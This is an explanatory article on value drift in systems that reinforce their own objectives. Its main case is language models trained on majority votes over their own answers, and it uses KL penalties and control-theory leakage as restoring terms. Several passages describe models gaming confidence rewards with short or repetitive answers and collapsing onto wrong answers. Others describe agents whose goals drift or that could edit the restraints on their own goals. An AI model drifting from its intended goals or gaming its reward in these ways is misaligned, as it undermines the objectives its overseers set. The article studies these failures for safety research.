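# Value drift in systems that reinforce their own objectives, and whether a restoring term can hold them at an anchor

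## What it means for an objective to drift from an anchor

Value drift is a gradual change in what a system pursues, away from what its makers intended. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Value Drift* applies the term to both people and machines whose values or goals change over time, often in ways nobody intended. In artificial intelligence, the problem is most serious when a system helps produce the signal that shapes it, for example by grading its own answers or training on text it wrote earlier. A small departure from the intended goal can then reinforce itself.

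Majority voting can be used to train a language model on mathematics problems that come without answers. For each problem, the training program draws several solutions from the model, treats the most common final answer as correct, and adjusts the model so that solutions ending in that answer become more likely. Developers use this method because trusted answers are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach expert level. It works well when the most common answer is usually right. But suppose that on one problem the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins a vote among three samples about 65% of the time, so on average training raises its share above 60% and makes it even more likely to win the next vote.

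In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. They prove that if the leading answer keeps its lead and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving the initial majority answer every time. Training therefore makes the model consistently right or consistently wrong, depending on whether that initial answer was correct. The self-assigned reward is the same either way, because the model's answers agree completely.

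### Objective, anchor and deviation

The *objective* of a system is what training selects its behaviour for, or what the system plans to achieve, which may differ from what the designers wrote down. In the example, training selects for agreement even though the designers wanted correct answers. The *anchor* is the fixed reference the objective should stay close to: a stored model, a dataset, a written specification or a human judgement. *Value drift*, in the strict sense, is a cumulative change of the objective away from the anchor over training steps, turns of a conversation or self-modifications. The *deviation*, x, is the distance between the objective and the anchor along one measured direction.

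Choosing the direction in which to measure drift takes some work. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to successive saved versions of language models during training. They used a second model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and measured the drift between two versions as the change in the average probability of each stance. One small model moved by 0.38 towards neutrality on immigration while it trained on a collection of real chat conversations, and the shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. This measure shows how far the model moved but little about why. In this case, outside data caused the drift, and no self-reinforcing loop was involved.

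A goal might also drift without a consistent push in any direction. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select at each step for good scores on fixed but unreliable tests. They argue by analogy with thermodynamics that an aligned system is a very specific configuration, like a warm pot in a cold room, and that haphazard changes tend to lead to less specific ones. But they point out that misalignment that stays hidden from the tests is also a very specific configuration, so something else has to explain why changes would lead to it. They judge the hypothesis probably false for the language-model agents of the time and leave it open for more powerful ones.

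Random changes add up slowly. A hundred independent nudges of equal size typically leave a system about ten nudges from where it began. In *self-reinforcement*, a system's outputs strengthen the tendency that produced them, so a deviation compounds at some rate a. A deviation that grows by 1% a step is 2.7 times its original size after a hundred steps and, if nothing stops it, about 21,000 times after a thousand. The *restoring term* is any part of the update that pushes the objective back towards the anchor, with a force that increases the further the objective has moved. Its strength is k, and whether the system stays near the anchor depends largely on whether k exceeds a.

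The anchor has to bring in something that the loop does not already contain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an anchor as the point where outside information or judgement enters a system, and gives a short proof of this requirement. Suppose two runs leave identical internal records, but the goal has drifted in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict on both, so it gets one wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. The paper's example is a bibliography, where an entry can look complete whether or not the cited paper exists, and only a literature search can show whether it does. A unanimous vote among a model's own samples has the same weakness. The argument does not cover tasks where the record is enough to determine the verdict, such as checking a formal proof. In those tasks, the outside judgement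 can come in earlier, when people write the specification.

### Policies, rewards and distances

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score called a *reward*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that starts with no rule for when to heat. The thermostat measures the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many attempts it learns a sensible rule, called its *policy*, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well.

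Nothing the thermostat does can change what counts as 70°F, whereas majority voting recomputes its target from the policy it is training. The resulting score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Most rewards for language models are proxies, and Lambert notes that optimising a proxy too hard is a constant risk. The majority-voting proxy is unusual because it also changes with the model.

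Two scales help in following such movement. The *logit* of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, z = ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at even odds and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in units called nats, and is zero when they are equal. For two possible answers, with probability p under the current policy and q under the comparison policy, it is

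D = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

The comparison policy is usually a *reference model*, a copy of the model saved before training. Here, as in the example, the reference model gives the leading answer a probability of 0.6. The table shows the model as training sharpens it. The last column is the average push on the logit from one majority vote among three samples. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives this push as p(1−p)(2p−1).

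| Probability of leading answer | Logit | KL divergence from reference (nats) | Average push from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.09 | 0.096 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 0.043 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.51 | 0 |

The push always favors whichever answer is ahead, and the formula for it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The push vanishes at even odds and again at certainty, where there is no probability left to move. A model that has reached certainty, giving its second answer zero probability, is infinitely far from its reference in logits but only half a nat away on the other scale.

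A *KL penalty* turns this distance into a restoring term. The training program subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so a large β keeps the model near its reference and a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward. In the example, if each output that gives the leading answer earns 1, moving from 0.60 to 0.95 raises the average reward by 0.35. The penalty for that move is 0.033 when β = 0.1 and 0.33, almost the entire gain, when β = 1.

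### Four loops

A system can assign its own reward based on agreement among several attempts, as in majority voting, or on its confidence in a single attempt, measured from the model's own probabilities. He et al. call both kinds of reward intrinsic and contrast them with external rewards, such as those from running a program against tests, which do not depend on the state of the model. Under an intrinsic reward, every change to the policy also changes how its outputs are scored.

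Retraining a model on its own outputs creates a feedback loop, because whatever the model overproduces takes up too large a share of the next version's training data. Li and colleagues review evidence that models can degrade over generations when generated text replaces the original data, and that the outcome depends on which real data remain. Screening the generated text for harmful content may not be enough to preserve safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined after self-training even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

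Drift can also occur while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A language model generates text based on what is already in its context. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, that context includes a record of its own earlier actions, so it can continue a pattern that began with an early lapse. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study this kind of goal drift, including early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a means such as making money becomes a permanent end. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through memory that several agents share, and concludes that safeguards applied only during training may miss it. Stored memories can also carry feedback from one task to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that save highly rated episodes and retrieve them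 later to guide similar decisions.

Finally, a system might change its goals directly, by rewriting the instructions, memory or code that hold them. Clymer and colleagues imagine an assistant with long-term memory that sometimes decides to revise its values after thinking about moral philosophy, and at other times notices that its attitude to democracy, say, has changed but doesn't know why. This forms a loop because the system's present goals help choose its next ones. The loop can favour stability. *The alignment stability problem* argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent that plans by consequences will try to prevent its goals from changing. But the essay questions whether this is enough for a system with many goals that keeps learning, because learning can change how the system interprets its goals even if it never decides to change them.

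### Changes that resemble drift

A reader commenting on the post by Clymer and colleagues argues that if developers train a model only to complete tasks and get coherent bad behaviour, they have trained for the wrong goal, and nothing has drifted. An objective that was wrong from the start shows a deviation at the first measurement, and that deviation need not grow, whereas drift starts small and accumulates. Telling them apart therefore requires a measurement at the beginning.

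The effects of an unclear instruction can likewise be mistaken for drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini struggled to keep to its assigned goal under a weakly worded prompt but did so consistently under a stronger one, which suggests that some of the measured drift was uncertainty about the goal. Majority voting is harder to classify, because its designers chose an imperfect reward at the outset, but what that reward favours on any given problem depends on how the model has already changed.

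Drift is also distinct from loss of ability. The models that Bhatia and colleagues trained changed their stances with no decline on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which game-playing policies kept their navigation skills in a changed environment but used them to pursue something that had only correlated with reward during training. A model can also lose ability without adopting a new aim, as when a damaged model produces incoherent text. Anyone relying on benchmark scores alone will therefore miss some drift and mistake some loss of ability for drift. *Collapse*, the end state in which a self-assessed reward is near its maximum while true performance has fallen, can involve both a changed objective and lost skill, which is one reason it is hard to diagnose from a single score.

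People also change a system's goal on purpose. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) therefore defines task drift as a shift in the governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source, and distinguishes it from ordinary refinement. A coding agent fixing a login bug is still on task if it also updates a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts tuning unrelated database queries. An authorised revision moves the anchor, and deviation is then measured from the new position. A restoring term that kept pulling towards the old anchor would work against the system's owners, so it is important to settle who may change a goal.

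### The question in three parts

Whether a restoring term can hold an objective at its anchor depends on whether the deviation stays bounded, how large it is when it settles, and whether the anchor is the right place to hold the objective.

He and colleagues calculate that if the leading answer stayed the same and the KL penalty compared the model with a given reference, training would settle where that answer's logit is 1/β above its reference value. In the two-answer example, with β = 1 and a reference fixed at 0.60, the leading answer's probability stops at 0.80, a bounded deviation of one logit. If each round instead takes the newly trained model as its reference, the probability rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97, and continues towards certainty. The penalty is equally strong in both versions, but in the second the anchor moves with the model. This is an idealised calculation for a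 single problem, and actual training takes only part of each step. A larger β would keep the model closer to the fixed reference, but the leading answer in this example was wrong, so a model held exactly at that reference would still be wrong three times in five.

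## When a restoring force outweighs self-reinforcement

In the two-answer example, a penalty tied to a fixed reference let the model move one logit and then stopped it. The same penalty tied to a moving reference never stopped it. One equation describes both outcomes:

dx = (a−k)x dt + b dt + σ dW.

Here x is the deviation and dx is its change over a short time dt, measured in steps. Self-reinforcement contributes ax, which doubles when the deviation doubles. The restoring term contributes −kx. The constant b is a steady bias that does not depend on x, such as the bias from a grader that scores long answers slightly too high. The last term, σ dW, is noise, made up of independent random changes that average zero and add σ² to the variance of x per step.

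Real systems rarely follow this linear equation exactly, so a is best read as the slope of the push near the anchor. For a majority vote among three samples, Ding's formula for the push on the logit z is p(1−p)(2p−1). This is close to z/8 near even odds, which makes a about 1/8 per unit of learning rate. Further out, the push levels off and then fades, so the linear equation holds only near even odds.

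### The threshold at k = a

Because the noise averages zero, the mean deviation m changes at the rate (a−k)m + b. The variance v follows a similar rule. In a short time dt, the first term of the equation stretches every deviation by a factor of 1 + (a−k)dt, which multiplies the variance by about 1 + 2(a−k)dt, and the noise adds σ² dt. So

dm/dt = (a−k)m + b and dv/dt = 2(a−k)v + σ².

Whether a deviation grows or shrinks depends on the sign of a−k. In a system with a = 0.10, b = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, a deviation grows by about 10% a step if nothing corrects it.

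If the restoring force k is weaker than the self-reinforcement a, deviations grow exponentially. With k = 0.05, the net growth rate is 0.05, and a deviation doubles about every 14 steps. Even a system that starts exactly at the anchor drifts away, because the bias soon creates a deviation, which then grows. The mean reaches 0.2 after 14 steps and about 29 after 100.

If k equals a, the restoring force and the self-reinforcement cancel, leaving only the bias b and the noise. The mean deviation then grows as bt and the variance as σ²t. In the example, the mean deviation after 100 steps is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If b is zero, the deviation follows a pure random walk. The moving reference is a case with bias. Its penalty opposes each round's change but not the accumulated deviation, so the logit rises by 1/β every round.

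When the restoring strength k exceeds the self-reinforcement rate a, the mean offset from the anchor settles at b/(k−a) and the variance at σ²/(2(k−a)). With k = 0.15, the mean offset settles at 0.2 and the standard deviation at about 0.16.

A restoring term therefore bounds drift without removing it. In the last case, the system still settles away from its anchor on average, and its deviation exceeds 0.5 about 3% of the time. Strengthening the pull has diminishing returns. Doubling the margin k−a halves the offset but divides the standard deviation by only 1.4. Engineers often add a correction that accumulates past deviations until the steady offset is gone. The self-adjusting multipliers used to enforce constraints work on the same principle. Such a correction requires an accurate measurement of x, because an error in that measurement becomes a new offset.

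The margin k−a also determines how fast the system recovers from a shock. Recovery takes about 1/(k−a) steps, so with a = 0.10 it takes 20 steps at k = 0.15 and 100 steps at k = 0.11. Unusually slow recovery can therefore be a sign that a system is close to the threshold, even before the deviation is large enough to cause alarm.

### Corrections that are too strong or too late

Training proceeds in separate steps, and each correction responds to the deviation at the start of its step. The equation becomes

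x(t+1) = (1+a−k)x(t) + b + noise.

A deviation now shrinks only if the multiplier 1+a−k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between a and a+2. The table shows the results for the same a, b and σ.

| k | Multiplier | Mean offset | Standard deviation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | none reached | grows | doubles about every 14 steps |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | grows by 0.01 a step | grows | random walk with bias |
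| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.16 | slow return |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.08 | faster return |
| 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | full correction in one step |
| 2.00 | −0.90 | 0.005 | 0.11 | overshoots, swings die out slowly |
| 2.20 | −1.10 | none reached | grows | swings grow by 10% a step |

The mean offset keeps falling as k rises towards 2.1, but the random variation around it is smallest at k = 1.1. A stronger pull overshoots the anchor, so each random disturbance causes a series of swings. In *Drift No More*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fitted a line of this kind to conversations with language models, and one of their estimates of k−a was 2.44, above the limit of 2. The divergence they measured did not keep growing, as it would above that limit, so the high estimate is probably due to noise in a short series.

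The multiplier is convenient for designing a correction, as an image-analysis system shows. The Segment Anything Model outlines an object when given a prompt such as a box around it. Biologists can follow a cell structure through a stack of microscope slices by turning each predicted outline into the next prompt, but errors can build up. *DeCoDrift* (Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman, 2026) averages each proposed prompt with the initial prompt and the previous prompt, using weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. If errors in the plain loop neither grow nor shrink, the averaging cuts the multiplier from 1 to 1.3/1.7, about 0.76.

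In their tests, the model's attention still drifted from its starting pattern. The measured drift fell from 0.156 to 0.126, while a comparison system with anchors taken from the correct outlines reached 0.049, so the anchored loop closed only 28% of the gap. One probable reason is that the object changes from slice to slice, so a pull towards the initial prompt also acts as a bias. By the same formula, averaging with only the previous prompt brings a multiplier above 1 closer to 1 but never below it. When Tabib and his co-workers tried smoothing over time without the anchor, drift did not change and their overall score fell.

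Delay can also destabilize the system, even when a = 0. Suppose the correction responds to the deviation τ steps ago, so that dx/dt = −k x(t−τ). At the edge of stability, the deviation follows a steady cycle, x = sin(ωt), and changes at the rate ω cos(ωt). The delayed correction, −k sin(ωt−ωτ), equals that rate when ωτ = π/2, a quarter of a cycle, and ω = k. The system is therefore stable only if kτ is below π/2. At k = 0.15, the delay can be up to about 10 steps.

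Self-reinforcement shortens the allowable delay because the deviation grows before the correction arrives. When a is above zero, the delay must be less than arccos(a/k)/√(k²−a²). For a = 0.10, the limit is 7.5 steps at k = 0.15 and 4.4 steps at k = 0.30, so a stronger pull has to arrive sooner. As k falls towards a, the limit rises towards a maximum of 1/a, which is 10 steps here. If reviewers correct this system in proportion to evidence more than 10 steps old, no strength of correction will hold it at the anchor.

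### Basins and escape

The pull in the linear model grows in proportion to the deviation, so it can bring the system back from any distance. Many corrections weaken as the deviation grows. For example, a training program that rewards samples close to the anchor has nothing to reward once the model stops producing them.

Suppose the pull is kx/(1+x²), which is close to kx near the anchor, peaks at x = 1 and then declines. With a = 0.10, b = 0.01 and k = 0.15 as before, the forces balance at x = 0.24 and x = 0.50. These are *fixed points*, states that the update leaves unchanged. Small disturbances die out at 0.24, so that point is stable, but they grow at 0.50. A system pushed to 0.45 returns to 0.24, but one pushed to 0.55 never does. The *basin*, the region from which the system returns to 0.24, runs from −0.84 to 0.50.

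Noise can carry the system out of its basin without any large shock. At σ = 0.05, the deviation takes about 80 steps on average to get from 0.24 to the edge. At σ = 0.01 it takes about 60,000, because the expected time grows exponentially with 1/σ². The quieter system would therefore nearly always appear stable in a test lasting a few thousand steps. Once the system has left the basin, the pull is too weak to return it even if k is restored to its original value, so someone has to move it back.

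Even when the restoring pull is strong on average, fluctuations in its strength can cause large excursions. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, simulated a system whose restoring rate varied randomly around an average of 1. The path stays near zero for long stretches, then breaks into irregular bursts. When the earlier variance calculation includes this noise, the variance stays finite only if the noise variance of the restoring rate, per unit of time, is less than 2(k−a). A penalty estimated from a few samples in each batch fluctuates in this way, so its average strength alone does not determine how large the excursions will be.

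### Many directions at once

An objective can drift in many directions, each with its own rate of self-reinforcement, a. Suppose a is 0.10 in one direction and 0.02 in another. A pull of 0.05 on both stops drift in the slower direction but not in the faster one. A pull of 0.50 on only the slower direction leaves drift in the faster one doubling every seven steps. The average pull is much larger in the second case, but the outcome is no better because the objective still drifts in the faster direction.

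In general, x becomes a list of deviations, and the rates a and k become matrices A and K. If both matrices are symmetric, so that any two directions influence each other equally, every deviation shrinks exactly when all the eigenvalues of A−K are negative. An eigenvalue is the growth rate along a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. A restoring term that acts on ten independent directions cannot hold a system with eleven self-reinforcing ones, however strong it is, because it does not act on some combination of the eleven. A correction built from the eleven topics that Bhatia and colleagues measured could let a self-reinforcing change in a twelfth topic grow.

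When directions influence each other unequally, a stable system can still move far from its anchor before returning. Suppose two deviations each decay at a rate of 0.05, but the second also feeds the first at a rate of 1. A unit deviation in the second then drives the first up to about 7.4 after 20 steps before both die away. The system passes the eigenvalue test for stability, but this temporary excursion would carry it out of a small basin of attraction.

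### Leakage in adaptive control

Control engineers met this problem decades ago in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while they operate, for example to steady an aircraft whose exact dynamics are unknown. By about 1980, theorists had proved that such controllers work under ideal conditions, but the proofs left out disturbances, and those disturbances made the learned parameters drift.

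Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, work through a small example. A quantity y should stay at zero, but left alone it grows at a rate of 3. The controller pushes back with a learned gain g, and together they give

dy/dt = (2−g)y − 0.5y³ + d and dg/dt = 10y²,

where d is an outside disturbance. The controller does not know the growth rate of 3. It raises g whenever y is away from zero, and once g exceeds 2 the error dies out. Without a disturbance, y goes to zero and g stops changing. A disturbance that keeps oscillating never lets y rest, and because y² is never negative, g can only climb. The control signal slowly grows with it. On a real machine, a gain that rises without limit eventually excites vibrations or delays that the designers left out of their model, and the whole loop can become unstable.

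The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the general mechanism of drift. When the incoming signals carry too little information, the learning rule behaves like an integrator, adding up whatever reaches it, so a disturbance that does not average to zero produces a steady drift. One remedy is to use signals that vary enough to reveal every parameter. These create a pull towards the true values, so the controller needs no artificial restoring term.

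Drift can go unnoticed for a long time. Hovd and Bitmead write in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift* that the learned parameters usually settle on a set of values that explain the data equally well, and noise then moves them along that set. In one of their simulations, a constant input reveals only one combination of two parameters. The estimates quickly reach the line on which that combination is correct, then wander along it. Performance suffers only when the estimates approach values at which, according to the controller's model, the machine can barely be controlled. The controller then makes violent corrections, which engineers call *bursting*. The burst produces informative data, the estimates return to reasonable values, and the drift begins again. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) constructed a bursting scenario that applies to a wide class of estimation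 methods.

Ioannou and Kokotovic analysed parameter drift as one of five kinds of instability in *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984). The remedy associated with their work, called *leakage* or σ-modification, adds a pull on the learned parameter towards a value chosen in advance, often zero. In the small example, the learning rule becomes

dg/dt = 10y² − kg.

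Engineers write σ for the strength called k here. The gain can no longer grow forever, because the pull grows with it. Ioannou and Kokotovic proved that, under their modified controller, every path starting in a large region stays bounded and the errors shrink exponentially to a much smaller set. In the terms used above, the system has a large basin and settles near its target, though not on it.

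Leakage introduces bias. In their example, Karafyllis and Krstic set k to 0.5 and removed the disturbance. The original controller, without leakage, would have brought y to zero. With leakage, the gain g falls during every quiet period, and once it is below 2 the error begins to grow again. By their formula, the system settles at y of about 0.31 and g of about 1.95, where learning from the remaining error replaces what leaks away. This offset depends on the growth rate, which is unknown, so engineers cannot calculate it beforehand. Hovd and Bitmead remark that it takes a good deal of luck for the chosen reference values to describe the machine accurately.

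Leakage can also bring back the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that bursts can arise solely from the leakage term. The small example suggests that during calm periods, leakage removes what the controller has learned, until the machine goes out of control and the controller has to learn it again.

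Later designs try to apply the pull only where it is needed. Hovd and Bitmead restrict it to the directions in which the data are uninformative and rely on the data to constrain the rest. They tested this on a simulated machine with five unknown parameters and a signal rich enough to identify four. Over two million samples, the parameters drifted without leakage but not with directional leakage. Control performance was similar in both runs, so monitoring performance alone would not have revealed the drift. Another variant, e-modification, scales the pull by the size of the current error, so a controller that is working well loses little of what it has learned. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary leakage coincides with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of a neural network's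 weights. Much of machine learning therefore already uses a restoring term, usually with zero as its anchor.

The alternatives to leakage include projection, which keeps the parameters inside a region fixed in advance, and a dead zone, which stops learning while the error is small. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) note in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* that projection needs a known bound on the parameters, and that a dead zone alone protects the system only when starting errors and disturbances are limited. Leakage doesn't need a known bound on the parameters, which helps explain why it is popular despite its bias.

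*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) shows both the drift and a simple way to stop it on a physical machine. Paredes Salazar and Goel clamped a half-metre aluminium beam at one end, shook it 20 times a second and let an adaptive controller drive a second shaker to cancel the vibration. The controller succeeded at first, but it kept learning and its performance got worse as its parameters drifted. In a second run, the program froze the parameters whenever a running average of the vibration at the tip fell below a threshold, and the controller kept performing well. Freezing avoids the bias that leakage introduces, but it depends on a trustworthy outside measurement, in this case from a laser that recorded the beam's movement.

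### Hebbian learning and Oja's rule

Hebbian learning, a model of learning in the brain named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is a second case. In this model, a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. Suppose a model neuron receives inputs u through connections with weights w, and its output y is the weighted sum of those inputs. Hebb's rule adds a small multiple of yu to w. Larger weights produce larger outputs, which produce larger increases, so the weights grow exponentially. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the part of the weights that responds to the inputs' sum grows at a rate of 1.6, and the part that responds to their difference grows at 0.4.

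In 1982 Erkki Oja added a restoring term, changing the update to a multiple of yu − y²w. This term rises with the square of the output, so it overtakes the growth once the weights are large enough, and the length of w settles at 1. But it doesn't hold w to its starting direction. Almost any starting weights end up favouring the sum of the inputs, because that component outgrows the difference at a rate of 1.2. Even a neuron that began by responding almost entirely to the difference would end up responding to the sum, and measuring only the length of w would not reveal the change.

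### Where the comparison with goals ends

In these examples, the parameters drift. The vibration controller's goal, a still beam, is set outside the learning loop and never changes, and the laser measures progress towards it however far the parameters drift. A burst is undesirable, but it produces the error signal that brings the parameters back. When an objective drifts, that signal may be missing, as it is when a majority vote settles on a wrong answer.

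The choice of prior value also matters more for a goal than for a controller parameter. Pulling a parameter towards a poor value causes a measurable offset in the controller's performance, which engineers can weigh against the gain in stability. When a system is pulled towards a poorly specified goal, there may be no offset by the system's own measure, so people have to judge the result by other means.

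The equations also treat k as a design parameter that the system doesn't change. That is reasonable for a gain in a vibration controller, but an agent that can edit its own goals might also edit the term that restrains them. Contraction arguments, which aim to show that every rewrite shrinks the deviation by at least a fixed factor, must therefore also assume that the pull survives each rewrite.

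## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Engineers usually have to estimate the self-reinforcement rate a from a system's behaviour. With majority voting they can calculate it, because the reward follows a simple rule. They can also compare the calculation with real runs, because researchers have trained many models this way until the models failed.

### From a vote to a reward

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 18. The vote makes 12 the label, so the five solutions that reached it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training program then usually subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.625, so the five solutions end up with +0.375 and the other three with −0.625. The update makes the five more likely and the three less likely.

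If all eight solutions agree, each scores zero after the subtraction and the problem contributes nothing to the update, so a model that has reached full agreement stays there.

Confidence rewards instead use the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, the words and parts of words it writes one at a time. He and colleagues compared four such rewards with majority voting on the same small model and found that how each reward failed depended on how it was calculated. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers score lower, and the model learned to give very short ones. Two others average the model's uncertainty over the tokens, and the model lowered that average by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and the fourth reward, self-certainty, degraded more slowly. Self-certainty measures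 how far the model's probability distribution for each token is from uniform.

### Sharpening on a single problem

The theorem that He and colleagues proved about majority voting also describes how quickly the model settles on its initial majority answer. Once the model is nearly certain, the total probability of all other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, which is e^(−1/β) if each round of training runs to completion. Because the theorem uses a moving reference, β affects only the speed. In the end state, the model gives only the majority answer to that problem, and the solutions that lead to it keep their initial relative proportions, so the model has not found a new way to reach it.

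To check their assumptions, the researchers trained a model on four problems, one at a time, and drew 1,024 solutions at each step. Each problem's leading answer began with a share of between 7% and 15%. After 50 steps, its share was between 98.5% and 99.8%, and no other answer had ever taken the lead. An answer that is unlikely at first can therefore come to dominate, as long as it starts out more common than any other.

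Another test used a confidence reward, the average log-probability of the tokens, on 25 single problems. In 22 of them, training made the model surer of its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was right. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward usually happened to be correct, even though the model's default answer was not.

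Taking more samples does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the label. The vote in a small sample may not select the model's most likely answer, but the chance of this falls exponentially as the sample grows. The most likely answer may also be wrong, regardless of sample size. In the earlier two-answer example, going from three samples to 101 raises the wrong answer's chance of winning the vote from about 65% to about 98%. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that makes more cautious updates when the vote is split. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it still treats a wrong answer with a large majority as reliable.

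### Early gains and later collapse

Still, training on votes often improves a model at first. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model trained on votes scored at least as well on three sets of competition problems as the same model trained with correct answers.

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain all of the gain. In another of their experiments, a larger model specialised in mathematics trained on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition without seeing the answers. Its average accuracy reached 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 samples from the original model. Training had changed which answers were most common, as well as how often the model gave them.

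Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to the way problems share a model's weights. Each update combines the signals from a whole batch. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label has little influence even on its own problem. The wrong labels in a batch matter if they push in a common direction, which they did not do in five models at the start of training. The average update from votes pointed the same way as the average update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

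They then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. Flipping 20% by a single rule based on response length cut the average update's alignment with the correct update from 1 to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule made it point slightly away from the correct update.

These results help explain the early gains, but the training runs lasted only 20 steps. Over that time, the accuracy of the vote among samples on 500 test problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for a model trained on true answers. When Wilson and colleagues added up the errors from nine successive updates, the total grew slightly faster than a random walk would, which suggests that the errors share a small common component. Such a component could matter much more over hundreds of steps.

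In the longer runs by He and colleagues, the gains turned into losses. The voting reward kept rising while accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the number of samples and the KL penalty, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the settings that had helped most, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems. The starting model made a large difference. With deliberately aggressive settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing, and those that lasted longest tended to gain most from ordinary training with correct answers.

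The KL penalty had little effect. At β = 0.005, it brought small early gains, made training more erratic and delayed collapse by about 40 steps. He et al. attribute this to competing pressures, as the reward sharpens the model while the penalty pulls it back. The penalty's small size may be enough to explain the result. Even with a fixed reference, a penalty this small would let the leading answer rise by 1/β, or 200 logits, and the model would be effectively certain long before that point.

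### Why more problems make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also trained the model on random subsets of the collection, from 32 problems to 16,384, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems. With 512 or more, the voting reward consistently rose while correctness fell. When the model was trained on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority answer was wrong, it settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other competition problems.

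They suggest that training on a small set of problems leads the model to memorise isolated answers, whereas training on a large set changes its overall behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This describes the difference but does not explain why a model trained on many problems fails on all of them together.

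Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported an extreme case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained the same small model by majority vote on 7,500 problems, and it ended up answering "1" to nearly everything. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. Its training reward, which also included a point for correct formatting, rose to 1.996 out of 2.

A KL penalty can easily miss this kind of collapse because it adds up changes over every token of a solution, and the final answer takes up only a few of them. In the voting run, divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning tokens, so the overall divergence stayed low while accuracy approached zero.

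Ding offers an explanation for the role of dataset size. In the simplest version of the model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the logit of problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone. The number v is shared by all of them and stands for anything that moves every answer the same way, such as a general preference for "1". The constant λ is the strength of the sharing. With three samples per vote, the average push on a logit is F(z) = p(1−p)(2p−1), as before, and the logits change at the rate

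dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. Each uᵢ receives only its own 1/N of the training signal, but v collects the signal from every problem.

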